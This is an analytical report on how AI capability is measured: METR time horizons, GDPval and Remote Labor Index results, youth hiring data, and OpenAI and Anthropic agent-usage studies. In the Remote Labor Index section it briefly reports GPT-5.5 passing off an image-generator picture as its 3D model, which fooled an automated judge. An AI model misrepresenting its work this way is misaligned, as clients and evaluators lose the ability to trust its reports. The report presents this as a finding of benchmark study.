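| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
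| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a little more than tripling each year. The pace has since increased. In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year, and 89 days for models released since 2024.

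Part of this increase came from the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. On the new set, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. These revised estimates make the trend steeper. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

The January revision also raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This helped METR measure the strongest models, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others. METR later calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours could easily take 4. The longest estimates in any noisy list are also more likely to be too high than too low, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models.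 One attempt to correct for this lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR regards the correction as very uncertain.

In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting. The old method contained a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A handful of tasks can change the estimate as much as any of these corrections. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from a group of five machine-learning tasks on which the model did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised those five.

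METR's confidence intervals reflect some of this uncertainty. For Opus 4.6, Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The intervals mainly show how much a result might change with a different set of tasks. Since all the models attempt largely the same tasks, comparisons between models are more reliable than estimates of how long a task each can do. None of the revisions discussed here is nearly large enough to cancel the growth in task length from minutes to hours.

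That growth may not extend to every kind of work. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Developers can use such checks in reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. METR's original tasks are also easy to check by computer, which makes them convenient for testing and unusually well suited to current training methods. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

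### Running out of hard tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. By spring 2026, the best models were failing few of the tasks. No task in the January set was longer than 30 hours, so METR had little data to show where the right-hand side of the curve should fall.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert gives the central estimate as 17.4 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours. "At least 16 hours" fairly summarizes the central estimate, but the lower end of the interval is little more than one working day.

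One response to saturation is to combine many tests into a single index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that a test can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one if both score zero. Their statistical method links easy and hard tests so that researchers can compare models over a longer period. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's version of such an index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship between index scores and time horizons still holds beyond the range METR measured.

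METR has also tried replacing pass-or-fail scores with costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best two made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. However, the contest covers only one well-defined problem, and the estimate of human cost is very uncertain.

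### The November 2026 update

METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research and development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead deals with the speed of research inside one company. The revision's new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the old set, and others that are more open-ended.

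Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time for task length of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Both he and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) say METR's original chart showed a doubling time of four months. The original figure was seven months, so growth has sped up more than their accounts suggest.

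The models did worse when the work required judgement. In one task, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Designing a good test means deciding which ability is worth measuring and foreseeing how a system might pass without having it. AI researchers do this routinely, so the failure counts against the idea that these models can take over AI research completely. It is weaker evidence of how much they can speed up that research, since a researcher can choose the question and leave the programming to an agent. METR's staff were also judging work in their own specialty, where they presumably have high standards. The computer scientist Sayash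 Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Adding tasks like these makes measurement harder. Timing a week-long task requires a skilled person, preferably several, to spend a week on it, and some of them will fail. Researchers can save money by estimating the time instead, but the January tasks show how rough such estimates are. When no program can check the answer, METR also has to pay experts to judge each attempt. Experts may disagree about what counts as good work, which makes a pass rate on philosophical arguments harder to interpret than one on computer programs.

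### Unclear goals, other people and local knowledge

METR describes its two-hour tasks as work that a new employee or freelancer with little or no background knowledge could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time. A company that reads a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of its own experts' work will therefore overestimate what the AI can do.

Suppose a payroll program miscalculates overtime. In a test like METR's, the instructions would state the overtime rule and a program would check the corrected payments. In a real office, the programmer might discover that two departments interpret the rule differently, that a former manager promised the night staff an exception, and that nobody is sure who has the authority to decide. Resolving these questions could be harder than writing the code. Lee similarly points out that workplace goals change during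 a project and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it succeeded. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

The tasks AI can finish can be much shorter in work at AI companies than in METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. They therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly two or three hours, compared with about a week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time is about 9 minutes for work at Google and 16 minutes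 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Projections from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Naam concludes that the chart is badly misleading about real work. However, some of the gap comes from timing different people. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR times. If company staff are that much faster at their own work, a three- to fourfold gap remains, which messier tasks could plausibly explain.

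Knowledge of a particular organisation may be the hardest of these to include in a general test, because the testers would need an organisation of their own. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from staff at Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

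## AI on paid professional work

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, matched or beat experienced professionals on 71% of tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of paid work. But it completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Both tests use work that people do for money, so they bear directly on the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

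### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and account managers, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the paper includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on computers.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one, the test-taker acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote for a potential customer. The test-taker gets the customer's request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online and produces a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

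OpenAI used 220 of the tasks for its published comparisons. A second professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which takes over an hour on average. Graders can sometimes guess which work came from a person. For example, work by xAI's model Grok occasionally included the model's name.

In the first GDPval results, from October 2025, graders judged 47.6% of the work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the professional's or better. Claude did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra when it launched the model in September. The testing company Artificial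 Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, but its AI judge compares models only with one another, so the results don't show how they compare with professionals.

Most of the work that lost these comparisons was still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at a sample of GPT-5's losses. The experts rated about 29% of them unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They thought 23% were better than the professional's version, and most of the rest were acceptable but weaker. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, these ratings imply that no more than about 18% of its work was unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29). That is a good record for an assistant if somebody checks its work, but it would be poor for an employee who works alone.

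### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already finished, selected from 550 collected mostly through the freelance marketplace Upwork. For one of them, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Others include architectural plans, music arrangements, data analysis and a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but a few very large projects raise both averages. The medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

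An agent receives the client's brief and the same files the freelancer had, and works without further help. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether the project counts as automated. It counts only if the agent's version satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators agree with one another about 94% of the time.

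In the first results from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the best agent, Manus, passed only 2.5% of projects. Of the failures, 45.6% were of poor quality, including some with drawings that looked like a child's, and 35.7% had missing or unfinished pieces. Others had files that would not open or inconsistencies such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects had several of these problems.

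The best published score is now 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.)

Better working conditions explain some of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had an hour for each project and little suitable software. The latest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75%, even though it already had much more time and software than the first agents, so most of the later improvement probably came from the models and the critic.

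The 15.8% result on the Index predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may score much higher. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI reports 95.9% for Astra, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 67.5% for Fable 5. Design work of this kind makes up a good part of the Index.

Testing new models is slow because people have to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts matched those of human evaluators on older models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 presented an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom as a view of its 3D model, but the picture came from an image generator and the 3D model was misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI agents are weak at using 3D software.

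### Why the two scores are so far apart

Brand and Burnham compared both tests with APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law from the company Mercor. Their figures are from February 2026.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Origin | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, aiming to make them hard for AI | Finished freelance projects |
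| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Text and office documents | Short text answers | Images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Judge | Experts compare AI and human work | An AI checks a list of facts | Experts compare AI and human work |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Outside programming, the time a task takes people is evidently a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But APEX-Agents has shorter tasks than GDPval, and the best score on it was far lower. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success within the index did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet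 they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

Missing context doesn't explain much of the gap either, because both tests supply all the information needed. But it does affect how well either score carries over to office work. Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote some GDPval tasks to omit details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem, cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what it was being asked to do. APEX-Agents tests a related difficulty by surrounding the useful files with half-finished documents from unrelated projects, which may be one reason for its lower scores.

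The type of output probably accounts for most of the difference. GDPval tasks usually end in a report, a spreadsheet or an email, which language models handle well. Freelance projects often require an agent to build something in a visual program, look at it and correct it. Some harnesses also lacked the usual tools. For example, Photoshop doesn't run on the agents' Linux computers, so they had to use a free alternative. The early agents' few successes on the Index included writing reports and finding data, which resemble GDPval tasks, as well as making sound effects and logos.

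The standards differ too, although both tests measure whether the AI's work is at least as good as a person's. A GDPval grader chooses between two pieces of work that may both be flawed, so a report with one wrong figure can win if the professional's report is badly organised. Two graders agree on the winner only 71% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, the work has to be good enough to hand over to a client. An advertisement with excellent animation fails if the last ten seconds are missing. Having the Index's evaluators judge GDPval work by their own standard would show how much this difference affects the results.

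A strict standard also makes small errors add up. Suppose a cartoon advertisement takes twenty steps, such as timing the voiceover, drawing the van and matching each scene to the words, and an agent gets each step right 97% of the time. If one bad step spoils the advertisement, the chance of success is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

or about 54%. With sixty steps it falls to 16%. An agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time to finish a twenty-step project nine times out of ten.

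This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. An agent that corrected half of its mistakes would effectively get each step right 98.5% of the time and finish the twenty-step advertisement about 74% of the time, which is why a critic agent can help so much. The calculation is also hard to reconcile with the finding that longer projects don't fail more often, unless the number of steps that are risky for an AI depends little on the hours a person needs. For example, shading that takes an illustrator a day may be a single step for a model.

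### Astra's scores on computer and office work

OpenAI reported three other results for GPT-6 Astra that bear on paid work.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude score OpenAI lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% (Opus 5) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% (Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well an agent can use ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI's examples of this work include filling in online forms, updating customer records and installing software. Astra scored 72.6%, but this includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it isn't the share of tasks completed. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without an internet connection.

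OpenAI also lists Agents' Last Exam under computer use and AutomationBench under professional work. It published both scores without sample tasks, so it is hard to say what kind of job a score of 41% or 59% corresponds to. Comparing the models is more informative. Astra more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench within one generation of models, while its lead on the other two tests was small.

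### Employment in the United States, France and Canada

Employment figures so far show no large overall loss of jobs, though there are signs of trouble for young people entering some occupations. If AI could already replace most office workers, and employers had acted on it, the figures should show a large loss.

The clearest signs that AI is affecting employment come from the United States. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations whose tasks AI could do with less exposed ones. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the others. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with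 the others, up from a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The shortfall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people use AI more to assist their own work. Young workers also lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice. One would expect this pattern if AI had learned mostly from written material.

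Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, a reply to the 2025 version of the study, attributes the gap to the sharp rise in interest rates instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they control for exposure to rate rises or exclude technology firms. They also concede that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that part of the trend began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records do.

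A Banque de France study published in October 2026 found a similar pattern. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. That gap of 20.8 percentage points compares with 3.8 points among workers over 50. Permanent hiring of young software developers fell 42%. Hiring of young people across all contract types also fell 22.1% in the exposed occupations, so firms had not simply switched to temporary contracts.

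But fewer young people were leaving permanent jobs too. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that firms using AI intensively showed no statistically significant fall in total employment compared with other firms. The researchers measured how intensively firms used AI only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap appeared, so they could not establish that AI caused it.

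In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or led more people to leave or lose their jobs, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell less in jobs where AI might replace workers (from 3.2% to 3%) than in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%). The hiring rate in coding-heavy occupations also fell, but it had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, suspects that firms hired too many people during the pandemic.

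The Canadian age group is much wider than the American one and includes teenagers, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. Still, Canada's experience is a good reason not to attribute every fall in youth hiring to AI.

### From tasks to jobs

Modest effects on employment are weak evidence that AI lacks ability, because firms take time to change how they work. Earlier technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through the economy. Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, found that only 31% of French firms using generative AI had seen productivity gains. About two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used it in early 2026, but Genre and Parpais note that they used it mainly in support functions. In the bank's October study, only about 600 of some 6,000 firms reported intensive use. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) says in *Artificial Intelligence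 and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that researchers can't yet determine the total effect on jobs, partly because adoption remains modest.

The employment figures also predate the best models. The French hiring data end in March 2026 and the American data in June, while Astra came out in September. AI can also create work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours.

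High test scores don't show that AI could take over whole jobs. GDPval leaves out work that requires extensive unwritten knowledge, private data, a company's own software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing with the client. An account manager who prepares a quote for a hospital also has to find out what the hospital needs, negotiate the price and answer for any mistake. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores would change such jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

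Checking alone can use up much of the time that AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time needed for review, *w* is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough and *H* is the time the professional would take alone. For GPT-5, *H* was 404 minutes, *R* was 109 and *w* was 0.39. The model itself was about 90 times faster than a person, which makes *M* about 4.5 minutes. The total is

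4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

so the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as before. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, using the model was slower than doing the work alone.

If a newer model worked as fast as GPT-5 but succeeded 74% of the time, as GPT-5.2 Pro did, the professional would be about 1.8 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast if each review still took 109 minutes. These figures somewhat understate AI's benefit because they leave out the time supervisors spend checking people's work, but they also leave out the damage from disastrous mistakes that reviewers miss. An employer could save far more by dropping the review, but would then need a model that almost never makes such mistakes.

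## What usage records show about AI agents at work

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published studies of their own usage logs, which cover far more real work than any test. But the companies decide what to publish, and outsiders can't examine the conversations.

### What people use chatbots for

By July 2025 about 700 million people a week, or roughly 10% of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT on personal accounts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of messages on these accounts related to paid work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold.

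Nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for information, practical guidance (such as tutoring or a workout plan) or help with writing. Only 4.2% of messages concerned programming. Writing was the most common use at work. About two-thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or criticise text the user supplied.

Chatterji and colleagues also separated "asking" (seeking information or advice) from "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something). Asking made up 49% of all messages, while doing made up 40% of all messages and 56% of work messages. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users and that they are more than twice as likely to use it for doing at work as outside work. These figures still omit company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says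 they probably understate business and technical use.

Anthropic publishes a similar series on its Claude models, the Anthropic Economic Index. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and personal guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. People in computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude's use but hold 4% of American jobs. Drivers, cooks and builders account for a much smaller share of use than of jobs.

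The Index distinguishes "automation", in which the user hands over a task and gives little further input, from "augmentation", in which the user and the AI work on it together. How much people hand over depends heavily on the product. When people produce a blog post or article in Claude's ordinary chat or in Cowork, another Claude product, the median conversation takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. When they do so in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median session contains one human prompt. Claude Code sessions usually run on stronger models, but people delegated more in Claude Code even when the model was the same.

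AI agents should fail more often at longer and harder tasks, and the January 2026 edition offers a rough check on difficulty. According to a summary, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that require a college education and sped them up about twelvefold, compared with ninefold for high-school-level tasks. This success rate isn't comparable with METR's, because users choose the tasks and can correct Claude along the way.

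### How a model classifies private conversations

Language models, not researchers, read the messages behind these figures. In the ChatGPT study, software first removed names and other personal details. A language model then read each message, along with part of the preceding conversation, and chose a label from a list of categories. The researchers saw only the labels. Anthropic's studies work in much the same way, except that some of its classifiers read the transcript of an entire session.

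Some labels are easy to check. A separate automatic log showed code changes in more than 90% of the Claude Code sessions that a classifier had marked as creating or changing code. Estimates of how long a task would take a person are much less reliable. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex, tested such estimates from the small model GPT-5 mini on 1,000 programming contest problems. They correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. The estimates evidently distinguish short tasks from long ones, but any single estimate may be far off. Contest problems are also self-contained, unlike most office work.

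Classification errors matter most for rare events. If *s* is the true share of some kind of action, *c* the proportion of those actions that the classifier catches and *f* the proportion of all other actions that it flags by mistake, then

reported share = s × c + (1 − s) × f

Anthropic reports that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, but classifier errors could distort a share that small. Suppose the true share is 0.5%, and a classifier catches 80% of irreversible actions but also flags 0.4% of reversible ones. The reported share would be 0.005 × 0.8 + 0.995 × 0.004, or about 0.8%. Half of the flagged actions would be false alarms, and the classifier would have missed a fifth of the irreversible ones. These error rates are invented for illustration. The same rate of false alarms would hardly affect a finding that half of all actions involve programming.

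### How long agents work without a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

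Turn length is an imperfect measure of independence because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. Anthropic compares its longest turns, which last roughly 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours. It infers that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, but acknowledges that the two numbers measure different things. An agent might do several hours of human work in 42 minutes, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

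Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Johnston and colleagues compared people on personal plans, people in client organisations and OpenAI's own staff. They measured output in tokens, the fragments of text a model generates.

| June 2026 | Personal plans | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days, among users of ChatGPT or Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
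| Codex's share of tokens from both products | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used saved instructions ("skills") that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Few people use agents, but those few use them heavily. For the median OpenAI employee, Codex ran for 2.5 hours on 11 June. For the top 1% of employees, it ran for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock.

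Users are also giving agents larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of Codex users on personal plans made at least one request that GPT-5 mini judged would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. This is good evidence of what people now think is worth trying, but the study doesn't report how many of those requests succeeded. Some of the increase may also reflect heavier use, since people who make more requests are more likely to make at least one large one.

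### Approvals and interruptions

When Anthropic collected its autonomy data, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it proceed automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

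Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That fits both trends, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from typical beginners in more than practice, since those who disliked or distrusted the tool have probably stopped using it.

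Requiring users to approve each step may provide less supervision than it seems to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic suspects that approval has become a habit. The new default also makes later records harder to interpret, because an increase in automatic approval doesn't show growing trust if users have to change a setting to avoid it.

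Claude often stops on its own. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). In another 12% of cases, it needed a password or other access. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

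In 32% of interruptions, people corrected Claude or gave it technical context it lacked. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the important decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A plumber who wanted a program to track unpaid invoices would typically decide what counts as overdue, and Claude would decide how to store the dates. On Morris and colleagues' separate scale of autonomy, this division of decisions is closer to that of a collaborator than a fully autonomous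 agent.

Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The average rose to 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Prompts from experts led to about 12 actions on average, compared with five for novices.

Here "expert" means someone who knows the subject of the task, whether or not they can program. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must follow counts as an expert. This kind of knowledge mattered more than occupation. In sessions that produced code, software professionals achieved "verified success" 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%.

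A session counts as a verified success only if a classifier judges that the user did what they set out to do and there is hard evidence, such as a passed test or saved code. A session without such evidence may still have succeeded. Under a looser standard that counts partial success, the two groups' success rates were 89% and 88%.

| User's apparent expertise | Verified success | At least partial success |
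|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% |

These comparisons adjust for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the broad type of occupation. They may still exaggerate the benefit of expertise, because the classifier infers expertise from the same transcript it uses to judge success. One of its clues is whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, and a session that goes badly could make a competent person look like a novice. If the benefit is real, it counts against treating these agents as replacements for workers, because a novice who gives a job to a capable human professional should not need to know the subject.

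### Which fields use agents, and how risky their actions are

Many businesses build agents on Claude through its API, which lets other software use the model. In a sample of 998,481 actions by such agents, almost half were in software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for no more than a few per cent. Code is easy to test, so an agent's mistakes in it are easier to catch than mistakes in a legal opinion.

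The mix of work people give agents is slowly changing. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on data analysis and writing roughly doubled to 20%. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the number of weekly Codex users in companies' legal departments had grown 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold among engineers. But the number of legal users started from almost nothing, and in June the average legal user at the outside organisations that Johnston and colleagues studied still generated only 1.9% of their tokens with Codex.

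People outside technical jobs also use agents for a lot of technical work. Coding makes up almost 60% of agentic messages from designers at OpenAI's business customers, and recruiters devote 32% of theirs to operating computer systems or other agents. Across all functions, coding and operating systems or agents account for nearly 75% of agentic messages. Recruiters' use of agents is therefore weak evidence that agents can do recruiting work.

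Figures on how much of the world's code AI writes are harder to find. Anthropic reports that between late 2025 and June 2026, the share of projects with some coding-agent activity more than doubled on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. This measure treats a project in which an agent corrected a single line the same as a project the agent wrote from scratch. OpenAI says many developers no longer write code by hand, but gives no number.

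Anthropic estimates that 80% of the actions in its API sample came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic also estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of actions, with the share falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. These figures for human involvement are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none.

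Even if only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, these may add up, since agents take so many actions. A typical Claude Code session has about four prompts, each leading to about ten actions. At the average rate of 0.8%, 40 actions would include 0.32 irreversible ones, or about one every three sessions. Programming agents probably take fewer irreversible actions than agents that write to customers, so this is only a rough estimate.

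The groups of actions that Anthropic's classifier rated riskiest included planting hidden code to steal access keys, moving reactive chemicals in laboratories and retrieving patients' medical records. Many of the apparent thefts of keys were probably security tests. Anthropic can't tell from its records whether an agent that orders a financial trade is using real money.

### From wide use to general ability

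More than a billion people use ChatGPT, for tasks as different as recipes, contracts, homework and programming. No chess program or translation service could attract such varied use, so the records are strong evidence that these systems aren't narrow. But usefulness in nearly every occupation doesn't by itself show that a system has roughly the abilities of the people who work in them.

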